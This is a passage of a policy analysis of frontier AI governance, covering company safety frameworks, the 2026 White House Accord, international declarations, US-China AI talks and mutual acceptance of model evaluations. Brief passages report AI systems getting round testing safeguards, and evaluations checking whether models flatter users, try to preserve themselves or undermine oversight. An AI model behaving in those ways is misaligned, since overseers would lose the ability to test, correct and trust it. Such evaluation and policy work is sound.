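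A high score from outside assessors doesn't show that a company follows its framework. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that they are telling the truth. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain, so a lab that ignored a strong framework would still do well in their study. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, and proposes that companies hire independent reviewers to check. Staff can sometimes see violations that outsiders can't. Anthropic has a procedure for employees to report suspected violations of its policy, and in 2026 it added a way for them to ask about a possible violation informally.

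A company may do what it promised for reasons unrelated to the promise. All sixteen signatories of the White House commitments report what their models can do, but they would surely have done so anyway, because that is how they sell the models. Hart's outside observer could record this regularity without learning whether the companies accept a rule.

Wang and colleagues found that the first group of signatories averaged 69% and the second 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. Signing early or joining the forum may have made these companies more careful, but the gaps don't prove it. The companies that signed first may have been the ones whose habits already fitted the text, and Wang and colleagues lean towards this explanation. The forum's members are also among the richest companies in the group,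 and can afford staff to write long safety documents.

Law is another possible cause, and a growing one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A lab that updates its framework in 2026 may therefore be doing so to comply with the law rather than to keep the promises it made in Seoul.

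To separate these causes, we would want to know what each company did before it signed, and what similar companies did that never signed. None of the studies so far can supply that comparison. They give decent evidence that the leading labs do many of the things they promised, but very little evidence that the promises are the reason. Wang and colleagues suggest an easier remedy, in which each company would publish what it had done about a promise, and what it had changed, six months after making it.

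### The White House Accord of 2026

The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

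The companies agreed to four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, particularly in relation to cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure the models don't break into other people's systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes those that don't. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company deals with the problems reported.

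The Accord goes further than the earlier texts by requiring an outsider to check the controls. At Seoul the companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing their risks.

However, the Accord has no deadline and no penalty. Business Standard notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, so each company can presumably choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. The companies accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" in the meantime. John Austin took a similar view of the rules between states, which he thought were backed only by moral pressure.

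Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from the commitments of 2023: promises should define precisely what counts as fulfilment, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check whether they are kept. The Accord does poorly on the first, since "internal controls" could mean almost anything. It does somewhat better on the second, because five of the six signatories are frontier labs; the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips that the others use. As for public checking, the auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board. If an auditor finds serious failings next spring, the other five signatories may never hear of them, and so could not object.

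These six companies are also a narrower group than the Seoul signatories. All six are American, and they don't include Amazon or Microsoft, which signed in both 2023 and 2024.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they use the meetings to settle on a single test and cutoff for, say, biological weapons, they would have the common rule that their frameworks lack. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since rivals who agree on how carefully to develop a product may also be agreeing on how fast to develop it. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

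## What states have agreed, and whom they accept as parties

The White House Accord was between six companies and one government, but governments have also made agreements with one another. The first was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The signatories included the United States and China, the two states that matter most. They agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, that its developers have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, and that governments should work together to identify the risks. The declaration is not binding and sets no test or limit, so in Krasner's terms the signatories agreed on a principle but deferred the rules.

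China was accepted as a party to the statement of concern, but not yet as a partner in the practical work. It took no part in the testing agreement that a smaller group of governments reached with the leading labs on the second day.

### The later summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, but China did not. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the Paris summit nine months later as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety towards "action", meaning the adoption of AI. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed the Paris closing statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain, which had signed in Seoul, refused. A note at the top of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the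 Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses of AI, so its signatories agreed to nothing about weapons.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. A British spokesman quoted in City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* said the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. Britain therefore accepted the declaration's aim, which JD Vance, the American vice-president, disputed when he told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A refusal to sign isn't a breach, but the International Court of Justice's reasoning about excuses applies fairly well here. The British explanation supported the idea that states should have common rules for AI, and the American one counted against it.

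The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration consisted of voluntary initiatives, and the two governments are evidently willing to endorse the same text if it requires little of them.

### One treaty and two UN bodies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only text in this series that can legally bind states. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and it lets non-members join some of its treaties. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention on the first day, but China has not signed. Signatories must also ratify it to become parties, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

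States that ratify the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This duty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". Activities that protect national security are exempt, and the convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use. The convention is the only binding text, and it would therefore mostly not apply to a model that a lab is still training, even though OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards at that stage for the most dangerous models.

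The UN has tried to create institutions for all states. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Neither can make rules. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcoming the panel's first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 and encouraging experts from frontier labs to engage with it. The labs can provide evidence under this arrangement, but they have no say as parties.

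### The Call for Control

Guterres also welcomed a statement that the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched the same day. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) states that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed. The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The other countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

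The leaders demanded that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also demanded that governments coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They wanted UN members to explore a new international institution, which Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds at which states should act.

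The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. These four countries are home to all nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, counting Google DeepMind as British because its headquarters are in London. The Call is therefore mostly a request from states that buy and use frontier models to the states and companies that produce them. It still has some value, since the norm entrepreneurs Finnemore and Sikkink describe often start from a weak position, and twenty governments is a respectable number for a launch. But even a critical mass of states that use the models can't substitute for the few with authority over the companies that produce them.

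Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had chosen the wrong remedy. In *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a report from the Swiss financial news site Cash, he argues that society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing the EU's rules and existing laws against computer intrusion, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. On this view, governments should prosecute the labs and don't need their consent. The French president took nearly the opposite approach seven weeks later.

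### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, many by video link, to agree on what the French presidency calls the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three main commitments.

The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. It would cover loss of control over a model as well as misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would let outsiders compare two companies' results, which is very difficult now because companies use different thresholds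 and baselines. But the signatories have promised only to build the framework, so there is no common rule yet.

The second commitment, on responsibility, contains the most specific duties. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to set up mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. An outsider could at least ask each company whether it has such a mechanism and when it last tested it. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. Mistral and Black Forest Labs release the weights of some of their models, and neither company can shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. The developers acknowledge the related risk that users can strip the safeguards out of an open model, but make no specific promise about it.

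The promise on outside testing is looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and even then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that already gives an evaluator a few days with a model before release could presumably meet the promise by continuing to do so. As in Franck's continental shelf example, the limit is not fixed, and here it depends on what the companies already do.

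Under the second commitment, governments recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. The third commitment is to share information about serious incidents and give early warning of them. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, so the duties don't all fall on companies.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement had neither a timetable nor sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that it lacks teeth. CeSIA had co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which in 2025 urged governments to agree on prohibitions with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Seven weeks before that deadline, the signatories in Paris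 were still promising to work on a framework.

#### Who signed, and who only attended

The governments that signed have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, has nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

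Those three governments may have signed overnight, since the declaration was open to new endorsements. But someone at the Dutch ministry may instead have copied the list of participants in the meeting. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report from the United Arab Emirates, names the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron there, and together with France they are exactly the nine on the Dutch list. Six states certainly signed, but it would be unwise to count Britain's signature until the British government confirms it.

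The two versions also differ by a word. In the French and Dutch texts, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian text omits verification. The difference is probably left over from drafting and changes nobody's duties, but verification is the one item on the list that any agreement between rivals would depend on.

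The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc and BetaKit report that China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither list. According to Al Bayan, the EU had no official representative there, although it has the most developed law on the subject. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed Trump's Accord in September, so they don't object to all joint promises. They may prefer promises to their own government, or may have disliked something in this text, such as the duty to disclose known risks.

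#### What kind of party a lab is

Ten companies and at least six governments signed one document that gives duties to both, which is very direct evidence that the governments accept companies as parties. At Bletchley the governments made a declaration about the companies, and at Seoul the companies had a separate text. In Paris a single sentence commits "policy makers, researchers and developers" to build the common framework. The governments evidently give some weight to a company's promise and think they owe the companies something in return, including clear law.

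But developers that sign do not get the standing that states give one another. Under the second commitment, they comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. A lab therefore signs as a party while accepting another party's authority over it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the competent authority is mainly the United States, which did not sign. France can hold them to the declaration only through their business in Europe or by complaining.

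It was also easy to be accepted as a party in Paris. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, is listed on equal terms with OpenAI, and four civil society groups signed as well. If anyone with an interest may sign, a signature is little evidence that the others regard that signatory as essential to the agreement. What the signatories do next will be better evidence. If a French official publicly criticizes OpenAI for breaching the declaration and OpenAI responds by appealing to the declaration's terms, both will have treated it as a norm.

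| Text | United States | China | Companies sign the same text? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | No | On states that ratify, once in force |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | No | No |
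| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No | No |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | No | No |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Attended, did not sign | Did not sign | Yes | No |

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House recorded this in its written account of the meeting. The statement was clear, because it concerned one decision that very few people can make, but it included no means of verification. Neither government gave up much by making it, since neither is likely to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

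Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had shown limited enthusiasm before the talks, writing that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, 2026, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi*).

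The United States and China used different terms for the subject of their new dialogue. The White House said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. China's statement of 26 September, which The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", which stopped short of adopting the term.

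The choice of the term "super intelligence" is partly a matter of vanity, but it could have consequences. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which may not exist yet. If a later agreement limited "super intelligence" without defining it, either government could say that its present models don't qualify. Domestic statutes usually deal with this problem by defining their terms, but the dialogue has so far produced no definitions.

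On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

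### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports more than one rule from his remarks. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

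A drone that picks its own target in a minor border skirmish would breach the rule about any military decision, but it might be acceptable under the rule about major operations. If a model draws up 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list in a minute, a human is involved, but few people would call that control. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, worries about cases like this. He says that without defined limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

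The Chinese accounts are more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi asked Trump for a joint effort to keep people in control of AI and head off its security risks. That report is compatible with what Bessent said but doesn't mention the military. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It does say that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", so Chinese officials are willing to use the term when they report what he said.

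VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. There is therefore less evidence that the understanding is a shared rule than there is for the nuclear statement of 2024, even though the understanding covers far more. In the Nicaragua case, the judges still wanted to see practice even though both governments had affirmed the rule against force. Here one government has described a rule on television, and the other has published something vaguer. American practice doesn't settle the matter either. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the secretary of war announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Whether this fits the understanding depends on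 which of Bessent's sentences one takes as the rule.

### A club of two

In Shenzhen Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. A day later he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These positions may be contradictory, but they would be consistent if he objects to rules made by bodies in which many states have a voice and is willing to bargain with the one state he regards as a serious rival. He told the reporters at the White House that China was second in AI and suggested that nobody else was close.

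American conduct mostly fits this reading. The United States voted against the UN panel's members, and it sent its treasury secretary to Macron's meeting but did not sign. Yet it agreed to a standing dialogue with Beijing. If this reading is right, Washington gives China more recognition on AI than it gives Finland or France because it thinks China can do it more harm.

China speaks much more warmly of common rules. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to a Xinhua report cited by EconoTimes. But his government signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. Both include a request for independent evaluation of models, which would give outsiders a close look at Chinese labs. Beijing may also have been unwilling to accept restraints that Washington had declined, or may prefer to work through the UN.

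The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, so there was no result to judge at the end of November. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Sources told Patrick (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026) that the American hosts had removed much of the substance from the wider agenda. Anything on AI is therefore more likely to come from the two presidents than from the twenty members. Britain intends to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews.

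### Chips and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took new steps to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. It is unclear how much recognition means if one party is trying to deny the other the means to compete.

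Export controls are poor evidence that Washington rejects China as a party to agreements, because it has also applied them to US companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had been off the market for several weeks to comply with export controls. This didn't imply that the US government had stopped regarding Anthropic as a legitimate company. The chip restrictions show that Washington doesn't trust what China would do with the chips. A government can distrust a state in this way and still want commitments from it, and the distrust may make it want them more.

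They do make agreement harder in other ways. A government that expects to fall further behind has less reason to accept limits now, since they might make its disadvantage permanent. Chinese officials could also see an American proposal for joint restraint as the same policy under a friendlier name. They may not believe Bessent when he says that military rules have "nothing to do with competition".

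The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, concerns labs more than states. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI had made similar complaints about DeepSeek a year earlier. Anthropic and MiniMax had both signed the Seoul commitments.

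Anthropic's accusation treated the Chinese labs as actors capable of wrongdoing, not just as a hazard. But the standard it relied on came from its own terms of service and from American security concerns. The Seoul text has no rule about copying, and it is doubtful that labs in general accept one. American labs trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case that authors had brought over pirated books. A Chinese developer could ask why a rule against copying should apply first to Claude's answers.

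The dispute damages trust more than standing. A lab that believes a rival gained its abilities by fraud is unlikely to accept that rival's safety report, and has a reason to disclose less about its own models. Anthropic also argued that copied models may lack the original's safeguards, which makes its complaint about safety as well as business. If that is right, the copying makes common safety rules more necessary but harder for the two sides to agree on.

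### Rivalry and recognition in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union had worse relations than Washington and Beijing have now, but they still made binding agreements. On 8 May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, the port through which Soviet supplies reached North Vietnam. On 26 May he and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty in Moscow limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Although each government was still trying to defeat the other, they agreed in a declaration of principles from the same summit that differences of ideology need not prevent relations based on sovereignty and equality.

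They also signed these agreements during a technology embargo. From about 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to coordinate restrictions on selling advanced equipment, including computers, to the Soviet bloc. The chip restrictions of November 2026 closely resemble that policy. A state can therefore recognize a rival's standing while competing with it and trying to keep it technically behind.

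The missile treaty also shows what recognition can achieve once there is a written rule. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Few American officials believed this, but the Soviet government had accepted the rule by claiming an exception to it, as the United States did when it pleaded self-defence in the Nicaragua case. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar had been a violation.

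Nobody could have such an argument about the Shenzhen understanding, because there is no text to quote and a drone's software is much harder to photograph than a radar the size of a stadium. The treaty also created a standing commission where the two governments could raise doubts about compliance. The AI dialogue might grow into something similar, but so far its known purpose is to exchange good practice and warnings.

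The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they promised to limit during the Cold War, whereas private companies own the frontier models in the United States. If Trump promised Xi that no American lab would train a certain kind of model, he would need a way to hold OpenAI to it, and the voluntary White House Accord wouldn't provide one. The suspension of Anthropic's models suggests that his government can stop a company when it wants to, but Chinese negotiators would have to judge whether it would do so to keep a promise to them.

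## Accepting one another's tests and auditors

Mutual recognition of tests is attractive because it requires confidence in a procedure, which is easier to build than confidence in a rival government's intentions. Chinese negotiators who doubt an American promise might still believe an American test result if they knew how the testers had obtained it and who had checked their work.

Much cooperation on testing is limited to sharing methods, where institutes explain to each other how they test for a danger, or sharing results, where they report what they found. Accepting a result goes further, because the authority that receives the report skips its own test.

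### How chemical regulators do it

Chemical regulators have accepted each other's tests for more than forty years. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data*. It requires member countries to accept safety data from one another's laboratories, provided the laboratories followed agreed methods and working rules.

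Suppose a German company wants to sell a new weedkiller in Japan and has to show how poisonous it is to fish. It follows one of the more than 160 test guidelines that the OECD countries have agreed on. The guideline for fish sets the length of exposure (four days) and what to measure (the concentration that kills half the fish), so the Japanese regulator knows what the result means. The OECD has amended the guidelines almost every year, so agreed methods can keep up with the science.

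The laboratory must also follow the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, which govern how it runs and records studies. One named person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. The laboratory writes a plan in advance, records any departure from it and keeps the raw data. Staff who take no part in the study check compliance. American regulators had introduced similar rules in the 1970s, after discovering that a large contract laboratory called Industrial Bio-Test had invented some of its results.

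These rules would achieve little without laboratory inspections. According to the Government of Canada, a second OECD act in 1989 required each country to set up a programme to inspect laboratories and audit studies, and limited the duty of acceptance to countries that had done so. The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes on-site evaluations of each national programme. The Japanese regulator can rely on a German laboratory it has never visited because German officials have inspected it and foreign experts have evaluated Germany's inspection programme.

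The country must then accept the study but can draw its own conclusions. It might decide that the weedkiller is too dangerous to use near rice paddies, even if Germany has approved it. Each country also decides which tests to require. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

Because the duty covers data and not verdicts, a similar system for AI wouldn't need common thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define a dangerous level of biological ability differently, but all three could use the same test data and reach different decisions. The OECD system also doesn't depend on testers having no financial ties to the manufacturer. Chemical companies commission studies of their own products and may run them in their own laboratories, but the records and inspections make cheating harder. Concerns about who pays AI evaluators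 are reasonable, but inspections might address some of them.

### The network of government institutes

Governments that wanted a similar arrangement for AI would probably start with the network their testing institutes set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, one of the two states that matter most, is not a member.

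In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported. The new name drops "safety", which the American and British institutes had already removed from their names. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in February 2026 that the network had refocused on the science behind evaluation. The change may be a retreat from safety, but a system of mutual acceptance would need agreed measurements before anything else.

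The network has made some progress on them. In early 2026 it published a list of practices its members agreed on, along with open questions, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST. At a meeting in Seoul in July, it completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES (2026), named after the network's new initials. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who work outside the company that built the model. It covers how to choose a test that fits the question, which settings and scoring rules to record, how to draw out a model's full ability, and how to keep logs.

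UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) expresses the hope that it will make evaluations easier to compare, but mentions no duty to accept them. It is also much looser than an OECD test guideline, since two evaluators could follow it and still use entirely different tasks to test the same model for the same danger. The members are sharing methods through this document, but have not yet agreed on a single test that they would all run the same way.

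### What the joint tests found

The members have also tested models together three times. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The report on that exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers nine languages besides English, including Cantonese and Telugu. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

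The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the Singaporean strand in detail. The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a password hidden in a file of posts to publish. Two other models judged whether the agent had acted safely, and human annotators scored the same records.

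The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. A fail did not always mean that the agent had done harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't get its tools to work. A government that received only the pass rate could not tell how many of the failures were dangerous.

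The two judging models often disagreed with the human annotators. One gave a different verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. The annotators also disagreed with one another about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More computing power won't resolve disagreements like this, so people have to agree on what counts as safe, much as the OECD countries agreed on four days for the fish test.

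We can't tell from the exercise whether two institutes working separately would get the same result. Singapore ran the main tests and sent the output to the others to annotate. France ran a variation with a different model, and South Korea ran one with different model sizes and settings, so neither directly repeated Singapore's tests. There were also few tasks, and the main results came from a single run. Seah and colleagues acknowledge these limits and explain that the main aim was to improve the methods, more than to produce scores.

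Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the public records of all three exercises and found that the leading institutes ran the models each time. Australia ran independent tests in the two later exercises. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. Adan and colleagues caution that the records can't show whether the two countries chose this role.

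This matters for mutual acceptance because an institute that cannot run a test itself has to rely on a foreign result, whether or not it trusts the tester.

### Whether any government relies on another's result

No government has announced that it accepts another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. Even the United States and Britain, close allies with perhaps the most experienced institutes, test OpenAI's systems separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement with each institute, and the two have had different kinds of access. The institutes may rely on each other more in private, as allied intelligence services do, but other states could not treat an undisclosed practice as a rule.

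One reason is that a foreign result often has no domestic test to replace. The OECD duty matters to a chemical company because regulators require safety data before it can sell a chemical. Few governments require an evaluation before a lab releases a frontier model, so a lab with a British result has no required American test to skip. Laws that require audits could change this.

There is also good reason not to rush into accepting other countries' AI tests. A second team that examines an AI system may well find something the developers missed, whereas repeating a fish test under the same guideline mostly wastes fish. In 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's own experts at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, and changed their minds only after further work. If Britain had already tested the system and CAISI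 had accepted the result, OpenAI might have learned of the flaws much later. Duplicate testing is expensive, but it's probably worth it while the methods are this immature.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something similar. In early summer 2025 they agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings on 27 August. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their products' external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

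*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, try to preserve themselves or help with misuse, and whether they could undermine tests and human oversight. None appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The reasoning model o3 behaved best, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were among those more willing to help with misuse.

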